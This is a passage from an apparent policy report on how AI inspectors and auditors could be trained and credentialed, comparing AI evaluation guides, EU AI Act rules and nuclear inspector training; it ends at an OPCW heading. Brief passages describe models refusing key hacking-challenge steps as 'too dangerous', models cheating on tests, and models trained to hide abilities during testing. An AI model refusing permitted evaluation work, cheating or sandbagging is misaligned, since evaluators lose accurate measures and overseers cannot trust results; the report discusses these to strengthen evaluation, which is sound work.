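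These durations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium. MacKenzie concedes this, and also that designers who opposed a ban on nuclear testing had a motive to stress how much they learned from tests. He replies that the laboratories' computing specialists did not claim that programs were enough, though they might have gained from doing so. The best counter-example is probably the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they only had to design the bomb, not build it, and much of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came from manufacturing, such as casting high explosive so that it kept its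 shape.

MacKenzie's evidence therefore suggests that documents preserve a design better than they preserve the skill of making it work. An AI inspectorate has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because it can keep every test it has built and still lose the people who knew which results to distrust.

### Must an inspector have built models?

Inspectors seldom need to make the thing they inspect, but they might need what Collins calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a craft as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long time.

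Collins and his colleagues test for it with the imitation game, which they adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group puts questions to two hidden people, a real member and a pretender, and tries to tell which is which. Collins once played the pretender, after more than thirty years of studying gravitational-wave physicists. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven written questions about the field, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven of the researchers could not decide and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

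The test was small. Even if each judge had a one-in-four chance of spotting the pretender, all nine would fail about one time in thirteen. Other versions of the game support the same conclusion, though. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, are hard to catch when they pretend to have normal colour vision. People with normal colour vision give themselves away much more often when they pretend to be colour-blind, since few of them have spent time among colour-blind people. Immersion in the group's talk, rather than general cleverness, seems to be what matters.

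Someone who can pass as a physicist in writing cannot necessarily build a detector, and the go-betweens in the laser study could not teach what they had never done. Whether inspectors need hands-on experience therefore depends on the task. To interview a developer's engineers, or to notice that a safety report leaves out an obvious test, an inspector mainly needs to be able to discuss the field fluently, which they could learn by working closely with model builders. Inspectors carry out elicitation themselves, so they need to have practised it, but they can become good at building harnesses without ever having trained a frontier model.

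Inspectorates probably need people who have trained large models for two jobs: training a model further to draw out hidden abilities, and judging whether the records of a training run are plausible. The need may be rare but hard to foresee, as it was in Iraq in 1991, when inspectors had to know a method that the United States had long since abandoned in order to recognise the enrichment equipment. A sensible inspectorate would want a few former model builders and a larger number of people who have worked closely with them. Nobody has measured how long the second group would need to work with model builders, but the minimum is surely more than a two-week course and must be less than Collins's thirty years.

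### What the AI testing guides put on paper

AI evaluators have begun to write their craft down, and the guides are fairly frank about where the writing stops.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) gives researchers a checklist: set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data used to improve the model, fix glaring failures, and try the known prompting techniques before giving up. Researchers must also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. But it also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive and creative parts as "evolving norms". A working group looks after these norms, though in practice researchers still learn those parts from colleagues.

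METR's *Autonomy evals guide* leaves testers to decide which failures are spurious, meaning that a small fix would remove them, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. Testers can discount these, but the guide warns that they will overestimate a model if they mistake real failures for spurious ones. A failure caused by a missing tool is easy to classify, but it takes some experience of how models fail to tell whether a model that abandoned a long task halfway lost track of it or only assumed that a human would take over.

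Much of the software and engineering guidance needed for test design is now public. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, comes with a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026, AISI added an Engineering Playbook on the supporting infrastructure, including where to run untrusted code and how to audit calls to a model. AISI described much of this work as "rarely documented" and said that every team attempting serious evaluation had built it from scratch. Skill in choosing what to ask is harder to share. AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* (2024) recommends open-ended questions because they reveal more than multiple choice does, but says they are difficult to write and to grade automatically. AISI's team used detailed guidance for each answer to do the automatic grading.

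The fullest guide to reading transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did during a test) is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of AISI, METR and CAISI (the American institute since renamed CAISSI). They advise evaluators to read some transcripts by hand before automating anything, a step they say people are often tempted to skip. They suggest opening runs that barely passed or failed, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

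Their worked example shows why reading comes first. A model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. The team read low-scoring runs and found that the model had sometimes refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", so the score partly measured its willingness rather than its skill. They then wrote a program that searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and the wording changes between generations.

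Testing one model ten times on each of the 40 challenges produces 400 transcripts. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) puts a typical transcript at dozens of pages. At 36 pages each and two minutes a page, one person would need twelve 40-hour weeks to read them all, so much of the skill lies in choosing what to read. Dubois and colleagues have written down some good rules for choosing, but they say that much of the field's knowledge of log analysis is still in blog posts and internal reports.

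### The case that it is only undocumented

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that most of the craft is relational, like the banister rail: people could write it down but haven't yet. The undocumented part would then shrink whenever someone wrote some of it down. The sceptic could point to Apollo Research, which dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. It needed no apprenticeship to switch, and it gained features that it said would have taken months to build.

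AI assistants strengthen the case, because coding agents can write much of a harness and models now read other models' transcripts. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the American institute CAISI, explains that CAISI had run too many tests to check every transcript by hand, so it built AI reviewers to look for cheating.

The sceptic can also argue that craft knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field. AISI's 2025 checklist includes prompting a model to reason step by step, which many newer models do without being asked. Weapons designers could spend ten years learning their trade because the physics stayed the same, but an evaluator who spent ten years perfecting prompts would have learned skills for models that are no longer used.

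The point about tools holds for the volume of work but less so for judgement. Someone still has to decide whether an AI reviewer is good enough, and AISI's documentation for its transcript software tells users to measure a scanner's accuracy against transcripts that people have labelled. Those people have to be able to recognise a disguised refusal. In nuclear weapons work, too, buying equipment did not replace skill. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and useful computer programs, but MacKenzie still finds that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people.

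Rapid change weakens the case for long apprenticeships, but also for manuals. The weapons designer gave "too dynamic" as the reason for abandoning the textbook. A written rule about refusals fails when the next model refuses in new words, but a reader who has seen many refusals may still notice that something is off. The lasting skill is probably a habit of suspicion about odd results, which people seem to learn on real cases.

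The sceptic is probably right about most of the infrastructure and much of elicitation, but wrong about interpreting unfamiliar behaviour. A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Two groups of newcomers would get the same model, guides and AI assistants, but only one group would have an experienced colleague to help. If both groups elicited the same abilities and caught the same faulty results, an inspectorate could rely on manuals.

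### Ways of passing it on

Apprenticeship is the traditional method, and the IAEA still pairs new inspectors with mentors. It works best for teaching judgement, because newcomers see which results their senior colleagues doubt and can ask why. However, it takes time from senior staff, who are the scarcest. If an inspectorate of 34 people replaces a fifth of them each year, and each newcomer takes up a quarter of a senior colleague's time for the first year, mentoring uses the equivalent of about 1.7 full-time senior posts.

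Paired work costs less and doesn't need a master. Two evaluators read the same transcripts separately, classify each failure and then compare their classifications. Where they disagree, at least one of them has been using a rule that nobody wrote down. The pair also produces the labelled transcripts that automatic scanners need. But two inexperienced evaluators can agree on the same mistake.

Secondment, the loan of staff between organisations, moves knowledge along with the person who has it. Four of the twelve links through which the laser spread involved people moving for a long stay. One laboratory that had made contact only by letter found the link fragile until it placed students at the source. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States to test AI models jointly provided for exchanges of expert staff, according to AISI's announcement. A loan to a developer would teach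 more about how frontier models are made and what is normal inside the company. It carries the same risk of capture as a resident inspector's post, so secondees should probably not inspect their hosts for some time afterwards.

AI testing has an advantage over older crafts because its cases can be recorded and shared in full. A physicist in 1971 could not send a failed laser to a colleague, but an institute can give a newcomer the complete log of a puzzling run without the explanation and see whether the newcomer finds it. Recorded cases also remain when people leave, which matters most at bodies such as the OPCW that lose experienced staff as a matter of policy. A log records what the model did but not why an evaluator thought that run worth opening, so whoever solves a case should add the reason while they still remember it. Outdated cases also need to be removed regularly, or newcomers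 will learn to spot the refusals of models that are no longer in use.

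## What laws, standards and credentials require of AI auditors

Official requirements for AI auditors mostly list fields of knowledge and let others decide how well an auditor must know them. The EU's AI Act has the most extensive requirements, covering national regulators, the bodies that certify products and the experts who help the European Commission. Professional standards and certificates add detail, though mainly about how to run an audit.

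### National authorities and certifiers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason the legislators gave for the changes was that member states had been slow to set up their supervisors and certifiers. The amendments left almost all of the wording on staff competence unchanged, and it has applied since August 2025.

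Article 70 of the amended AI Act requires the national authorities to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available", as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The staff must have an in-depth understanding of AI and the data and computing behind it, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety, and must know the relevant standards and laws. The article sets no minimum number of staff and requires no degree or examination. It doesn't make clear whether each person needs all of this knowledge, but hardly anyone has it, so in practice the members of a team will have to cover the subjects between them.

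Each member state must reassess these competence requirements every year and update them if necessary. It must also report to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities have enough money and staff, but it judges their adequacy itself. The yearly review is probably the most useful part of the article, because a list of skills drawn up in 2024 would have left out many that testers of AI agents now need.

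Article 31 covers notified bodies, the organisations that a member state designates to certify high-risk systems. They must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system. Staff who carry out assessments may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not do consultancy work that could compromise its independence. A large body that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

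The Act allows a notified body to subcontract specific tasks, but the body needs enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. This rule is sensible for any inspectorate that plans to borrow specialists, because someone who cannot follow a biologist's reasoning cannot tell whether a confident biologist is competent. The in-house staff would not have to be biologists, but they would need to understand the field well enough to discuss it with biologists, which Collins calls interactional expertise. The Act also requires a notified body to get the consent of the company it is assessing before it subcontracts anything. An inspectorate examining an unwilling company could not work under that condition.

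A body applying to become a notified body can prove its competence with a certificate from its national accreditation body or with other documents. If it uses a certificate, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object instead of two months. The amendments also let certifiers of products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products under their existing status, if their competence and independence have already been checked. These certifiers must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

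The European Union also added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The list has separate codes for systems that process text, images or audio, a single code for generative AI, and another for emerging technologies, including AI agents. No code covers expertise in cyberattacks or biology. This gap matters little for assessing hiring software, but it makes the scheme a poor template for bodies that assess frontier models.

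### The Commission's staff and outside experts

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so for frontier AI, the expertise of its AI Office matters most. The Act describes that expertise only in general terms and does not give the Office a list of required skills like the one in Article 70. The binding text requires the Commission to develop expertise through the Office and, since July 2026, to give it "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. A recital (an introductory paragraph that explains the law but is not binding) adds that the Office should have enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise.

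The amendments also gave the Office new powers over AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its underlying model. Its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms, and question staff and record their answers. The Office will need investigators as well as engineers for this work. It may appoint outside experts and auditors, who must be independent, or borrow staff from national authorities that agree to lend them. The new article sets no standard of competence for any of these people. When a company breaks the rules, the Office can recover the full cost of its work on the case from that company, including staff costs, so a tight budget need not always limit staffing.

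The Act sets stricter requirements for experts who evaluate general-purpose models for the European Commission under Article 92. They must meet the same conditions as members of the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises the AI Office. Article 68 requires panel members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, to be independent of every AI provider, and to be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". The rules the Commission adopted in 2026 for these evaluations also cover how it selects the experts.

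If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission may then evaluate the model. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 and asked for expertise in general-purpose AI. It appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for two years. They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

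Selection for the panel also depends on nationality. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that each EU member state and associated European country has at least one expert, and none has more than three. The minimum of one per country fills about half the panel. At least 80% of the 60 experts must come from these countries, so at most 12 can come from anywhere else, including Britain and the United States, where AISI, METR and Apollo Research are based. The quotas ensure that every country is represented and don't prove that any member is weak, but a panel chosen purely for skill in testing frontier models would probably have had different members.

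During their term, panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This doesn't by itself exclude someone who left a developer the month before, which helps because the panel needs people who know how frontier models are made. Members must also publish a declaration of interests. The panel's rules provide for the European Commission to pay experts for tasks the AI Office requests, and member states can call on them too. The panel therefore works much like a roster, though the Act provides no training for panel members.

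### Evaluators in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, for developers of the most capable models, comes closer than the Act to describing a competent evaluator.

Developers who sign the code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information.

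For evaluation teams, the chapter asks for both technical expertise and knowledge of the particular risk. It suggests that people can show technical expertise through a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; by having developed a widely used evaluation method; or through several years of applied work in a relevant field. These criteria suit a young profession because they recognise what people have done. An engineer who left university early but built a good test suite could qualify. However, the criteria can be interpreted loosely, since nobody has defined "significant" expertise or said how similar the earlier work has to be.

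The code excuses developers from outside evaluation if they can find no one qualified, so raising the standard for evaluators without training more people could lead to fewer independent checks. The AI Office has begun to develop more detailed requirements for these evaluators. In a call for participants in a workshop on the subject, the European Commission described suitable independence and qualification requirements as critical to the credibility of external evaluation. The workshop did not cover the separate conditions for the scientific panel.

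### Standards for certifiers and certificates for people

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what they should contain. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including some for auditor competence, to the general rules for certification bodies.

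An auditor working to this standard might check that a developer assesses the risks of each new model, assigns someone to deal with them and keeps records. These checks are useful because a company that can't do these things is unlikely to be safe. But a certificate shows only that the company has a process. The company could follow it faithfully and still run weak tests that miss a dangerous ability, and an auditor with no experience of elicitation would have trouble noticing.

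Britain has started by developing the profession rather than by imposing a legal requirement. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for independent checks on AI systems. The roadmap proposed a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a description of the information assurance providers need from the companies they check. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but it did not create a licence for auditors. Defining the skills before certifying people seems the right order, because a certification exam has to test the right skills to be useful.

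Individuals can already earn certificates in AI auditing. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit credential, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor, which normally requires five years of relevant work and an examination. The AI examination is multiple choice and covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

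This certificate trains experienced auditors in AI. They should already know how to gather evidence, document findings and resist pressure from clients, which many machine-learning researchers have never had to do. But the entry condition excludes researchers who have spent years attacking models and have no audit credential, and the multiple-choice exam cannot show whether a candidate could elicit the full ability of a model that underperforms in testing. An inspectorate could reasonably look for the certificate in people who will examine a developer's records and procedures, but it would be of little use in assessing applicants for a red team.

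AI auditing has less settled material to examine candidates on than older audit professions do. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast it with auditing in finance, healthcare and software, which rests on established tools, metrics, processes and expertise. They note, for example, that the AI Act treats explainability (people's ability to understand how a system reaches its results) as essential but sets no specific rules or techniques for achieving it. Examiners can test candidates on what the Act says about explainability, but there is no agreed method for checking it that they could test.

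### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for a profession of frontier AI auditors. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust and in the time, access and people an audit needs.

| Level | Length | Main access | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
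| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors if needed | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, not paid by the company | Several million dollars a year |
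| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced site inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

*The costs are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who call them very uncertain.*

At the first level, the auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. In the plan's example, they might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at this level can miss abilities that appear only with sophisticated elicitation. If five developers each released four models a year, auditing every release at this level would cost $6 million to $12 million.

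Auditors at the second level repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it followed its release procedure. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a sophisticated fraud. At the third level, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, so they should catch most concealment. At the fourth, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, so these teams might need security clearances and members from several countries.

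The plan's estimate in January 2026 was that the second level could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. With significant investment, the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, though the plan describes both dates as uncertain.

The levels are a good guide to how far an audit relies on trust, but a weaker guide to how well the auditors did their work. A poor team with months of grey-box access could easily miss an ability that a very good team would find in three weeks through an API. A reader who sees "level 2" on a report therefore also needs some reason to think the auditors were competent, which accreditation is meant to provide.

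### The accreditation plan

Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier of accreditation for individuals, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, information security, biosecurity, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and control (whether safeguards would hold even if it did not). An organisation could earn accreditation by employing people with these credentials and having a system for managing the quality of its work. Governments might require accreditation when they buy AI services.

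The endorsements are the most promising part, because the work needs people with different expertise. Someone could hold the basic tier and the biosecurity endorsement without understanding computer networks. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. That role requires its own skills, since a chemist, a lawyer and a security engineer may mean different things by "high risk".

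People without accreditation could still work in limited roles such as technical analysis. This would keep the credential from shutting out newcomers, who could learn by working on real audits. It would also let an inspectorate use an outstanding attacker who does not want to take an exam.

The plan would also recruit staff from universities and give them extra training. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors have many of the necessary technical skills, and some would welcome the income and experience. This is probably the quickest way to find large numbers of technically able people who don't work for a developer, although many may want to work for one later. Academics also have teaching and research to do, so they would be better suited to a planned three-week evaluation than to an incident that needs ten people the next day.

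Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that independence rules reduce the supply of auditors. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Their plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Where a long waiting period would be too restrictive, someone who had recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. This seems better than a total ban, since a few tasks need former model builders.

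The overseer of auditors would be a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people able to find mistakes by highly paid specialists. It would therefore compete with other employers for the same scarce specialists. A second auditor could also check an audit by repeating it with the same access, but this would take even more of the specialists' time.

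### Does a credential predict a good audit?

Nobody appears to have shown that any credential predicts the quality of AI audits. The certificates are too new to have much of a record, and the accreditation plan is still a proposal. There is also no agreed measure of audit quality. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund research to find one, and suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement alone would be a weak test of a credential, though, because auditors who learned from the same syllabus may miss the same problems. A more informative test would be to give auditors with and without the credential a model with known flaws and count how many each group finds.

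There are reasons to have a credential even without such a study. A basic certificate gives newcomers something definite to learn, and it lets a lead auditor assume that a subcontractor knows how to handle confidential material and record evidence. It can also keep out people with no relevant knowledge, who might otherwise win work by charging less. A government that suddenly needs a hundred auditors can't spend a week interviewing each candidate, so a certificate would help it screen them.

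The main danger is that examiners will test knowledge of laws and procedures, because it is easier to mark than the ability to judge whether a model failed a task or merely gave up. If customers then treat the certificate as proof of skill, auditors will have reason to study for the examination instead of practising on models. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same problem in audits, where rigid standards can turn the work into box-ticking that misses the real risks.

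Technical credentials would also go out of date quickly. At OpenAI's recent pace of nearly five releases a year, a three-year endorsement would span about 14 releases from that company alone. Knowledge of audit ethics should last much longer than knowledge of how to elicit capabilities from a particular generation of models, so it would make sense to renew the basic tier rarely and the technical endorsements every year, preferably by having candidates work through recent cases. Examiners would need a steady supply of new ones, which only active testers can provide.

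An inspectorate hiring today could accept an audit certificate as evidence of procedural knowledge and give every technical candidate a practical test. For example, it could give the candidate two days and a fixed amount of computing power to find out what a model trained to hide an ability can do. A good result would not show that the person can work unsupervised inside a hostile company, so some supervised fieldwork also seems necessary, as it is for American nuclear inspectors before they qualify.

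## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors are trained

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors learn their work in much the same way everywhere. They take a course, sit tests, and then go on real inspections with an experienced colleague. The length of each stage has varied a great deal, and seems to have depended at least as much on money and the number of experienced colleagues available as on evidence about what makes a good inspector.

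### From recruit to inspector at the IAEA

The IAEA hires people who already understand nuclear technology and teaches them to inspect it. Its job advertisement *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) requires at least five years of relevant experience and a degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. According to an IAEA Bulletin article (2001), candidates for the same grade then needed six years' experience and a degree in science, engineering or possibly accounting. Information analysis and international relations suit a job that now involves a good deal of desk work on a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

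About 250 people apply to become IAEA inspectors each year, and the agency hires 15 to 25 of them, according to an undated IAEA article. Recent classes have been smaller. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors completed the introductory course in the year to June 2025 and another 11 began it in March 2025.

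The IAEA's Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards took ten weeks in 2001. It had grown to three months by 2010 (*Training the IAEA Inspectors*, IAEA Bulletin) and now takes six months, with ten modules. Recruits arrive with very different backgrounds, so the course has to bring them to a common level. In 2001, they studied the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel) and the IAEA's legal duties. They also learned to check a plant's accounts of its nuclear material, to measure the material without damaging it, and to use seals and cameras that reveal whether anyone has moved it.

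The 13 recruits in the 2010 class took written and oral tests. One of them, a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, said that by the end everyone was speaking "the language of the safeguards inspectors", whatever their background. Even people who know a technology well evidently have to learn how to inspect it. An Indonesian recruit who had worked for 20 years at a national nuclear agency, most recently as a senior safety engineer, still found much of the law and the verification methods new.

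After classroom teaching, recruits carry out a practice inspection at a working nuclear power plant. In the 2001 version, they audited the plant's records, verified its fresh and spent fuel, checked the seals and cameras, and documented everything as they would on a real inspection. To check spent fuel, inspectors use a special viewer to look for Cerenkov radiation, the faint blue glow the fuel gives off in its deep pool of water. An old or large plant may have thousands of fuel assemblies to check. Inspectors also need everyday practical knowledge. One inspector in Kazakhstan, working at −30 °C, kept a radiation detector inside his jacket because the cold would have cracked its display.

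A more experienced colleague usually supervises new inspectors on their first assignments, and they have a mentor for the first year. In 2001, they also had to return for further courses within a year or two, to learn more measurement techniques and how to inspect more complicated facilities.

Training continues throughout an inspector's career. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA ran 47 different courses for its safeguards staff, some more than once, for a total of 78. It held 34 of these outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states. The agency relies heavily on those states for sites and instructors, and it describes access to facilities as critical for inspectors to practise their skills.

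It is hard to say how many inspectors the IAEA has. It had 213 designated inspectors at the end of 2000 and 250 inspectors in 2010, and an undated IAEA article gives about 385. The latest figure, 350, comes from the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, which appeared after Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. These totals may not all count the same people. In 2001, about half of the safeguards department's roughly 600 staff were approved to inspect, but fewer had been designated.

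The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). With 350 inspectors, that is between eight and nine each, and more in practice because inspectors often work in teams. A visit to a power plant can take as little as four hours, while a full stocktaking at a large facility can take ten people two weeks. A new inspector therefore sees quite a few real cases in the first year, which few AI auditors could do today.

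### Learning to look for what nobody has declared

Inspectors used to spend most of their time checking that a country's declared nuclear material was in the locations listed in its accounts. After Iraq was found in 1991 to have run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities, the IAEA also had to look for undeclared material and activities. It added what it called an enhanced curriculum to the basic training.

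This curriculum, which the IAEA Bulletin described in 2001, began with a week-long seminar on the new system. Inspectors then learned environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces and sending the wipes to a laboratory that can find tiny traces of nuclear material. They also took a course on the design of research reactors and another on signs that a country might be working towards a weapon. In a course called "Enhanced Observational Skills", they practised noticing and remembering buildings and equipment, and working out whether what they had seen fitted the country's declaration.

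Other courses covered work at headquarters. Staff spent four days learning to combine inspection results with other information to evaluate a whole country, and typically a day on software for finding that information. Only the course on information security was compulsory for the entire department.

Separating what to look for from how to look was sensible, because someone who can recite a list of warning signs may still fail to notice one. Polanyi saw the same difficulty in medical students. An AI inspector might know that a company could submit a tamer model for testing than the one it deploys, and still miss the odd file name that reveals the substitution.

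The training section built its courses with a method borrowed from nuclear power plants, the Systematic Approach to Training. Trainers identify the competences a job requires, design and teach courses to produce them, and evaluate the results. Three IAEA staff members, one of whom headed the training section, concluded in their 2001 article that the method "assures the safeguards inspectors' competence". That seems too strong, because the evaluation can show that recruits learned the competences trainers had identified, but Iraq had just shown that trainers could miss an important one.

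The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the 17 capabilities that most need outside support, and the only one about staff skills is literacy in information technology, including AI. The agency also wants to train more inspectors in real facilities to measure spent fuel, build its expertise on centrifuge plants, and attract recruits from fields such as technology. It may therefore compete with AI inspectorates for some of the same people.

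### A traineeship for countries with little nuclear industry

The IAEA's preference for candidates with experience in the nuclear field favours countries that have a nuclear industry. Its inspectors came from 69 countries in 2001, but most were from industrialised ones, which had more seasoned professionals to offer.

Since 1983, the IAEA has run a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, aimed particularly at countries with little or no nuclear industry. Trainees are nominated by their governments. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards training*, the programme lasts ten months and combines workshops, mentoring and practical work at nuclear facilities, though the 2024 round ran for nine months. That round had eight participants, from countries including Namibia, Rwanda and Togo. The programme aims to produce more qualified candidates for the IAEA and for the national authorities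 that deal with it.

By mid-2025, 191 people from 75 countries had taken part, an average of between four and five a year. Even if all of them had joined the IAEA, they would have filled only a small part of its annual intake. They may be more useful in their home countries, because the agency depends on national authorities to keep accurate accounts of nuclear material. In 2024, the IAEA also launched TechTrack, for which it is seeking money to create up to 20 junior technical posts.

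### How the United States qualifies its nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the safety and security of American nuclear plants. It has set out in unusual detail what trainees may do at each stage of training and who decides when they are ready for the next. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives new inspectors 24 months to qualify fully. Resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, follow a separate programme.

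| Programme | Stage | What the trainee may do | Who approves the trainee at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most inspectors | Basic | Limited inspection tasks, once certified, under detailed supervision | The supervisor |
| Most inspectors | Proficiency | All inspections in the chosen field, once qualified, with routine supervision | A senior official, on the advice of a qualification board |
| Resident inspectors | Fundamental | Prepare for work at a reactor site | A mentor, task by task |
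| Resident inspectors | Basic | Learn the everyday duties under direct supervision | The supervisor, or someone the supervisor chooses, after watching the trainee on site |
| Resident inspectors | Apprentice | Do the everyday work alone and learn the harder parts from the senior resident | A senior official, on the advice of a practical assessment board |

The proficiency stage covers general inspection skills and one technical field, such as fire protection, cybersecurity or safety culture. Trainees record each completed activity in a qualification journal. The formal courses are not especially hard to pass. The pass mark for most written examinations is 70%, and trainees who fail can study the material they missed and try again. In courses without an examination, trainees pass by attending the whole course and completing the class activities.

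The qualification board is more demanding. It has at least three members, ranging from an inspector at the candidate's own level to a division director, and the candidate's immediate supervisor may not chair it. For about two hours, its members describe situations and ask the candidate what an inspector should do. The NRC tells them to limit technical questions and avoid long tests of factual recall. The board can recommend qualification, have the candidate work on specific weaknesses, or advise against another attempt. The chair also reports any weaknesses to headquarters, without the candidate's name, so that the NRC can check whether the training is at fault.

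Two hours of questions can show whether someone reasons like an inspector, but a person who talks well about inspections could pass and still miss problems at a plant. The programme for resident inspectors tests the work more directly. A mentor watches the trainee perform each task and compares the performance with a written standard. Before trainees begin the apprentice stage, the supervisor or another assessor observes whether they can determine the plant's condition, spot problems that need follow-up, and deal with plant staff at every level. In the final assessment, trainees perform selected tasks under pressure in a simulated environment, in front of at least three knowledgeable staff, who should be current or former resident inspectors.

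Experienced judges can recognise good work that would be hard to define in a rule, though they may also share the trainee's blind spots. The method takes a lot of their time, so it suits the NRC, which has many qualified inspectors, better than it would suit a new body with hardly any.

Inspectors must take refresher training to stay qualified. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Fuel Facility Inspectors* (2025) focuses this training on important tasks that are difficult and seldom arise. An operations inspector who moves to a different reactor site has two years to take a course specific to that reactor's manufacturer. So even in a mature technology, some of an inspector's knowledge applies only to one manufacturer's design.

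The NRC also allows borrowed technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors to support an inspection, but only under the guidance of someone who has. Recruits can get credit for earlier experience, and managers can ask them to take an examination instead of a course. An AI inspectorate could copy both practices almost unchanged, since many of its best technical people will arrive with years of experience but without knowing how to conduct an inspection.

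### Building the OPCW's inspectorate

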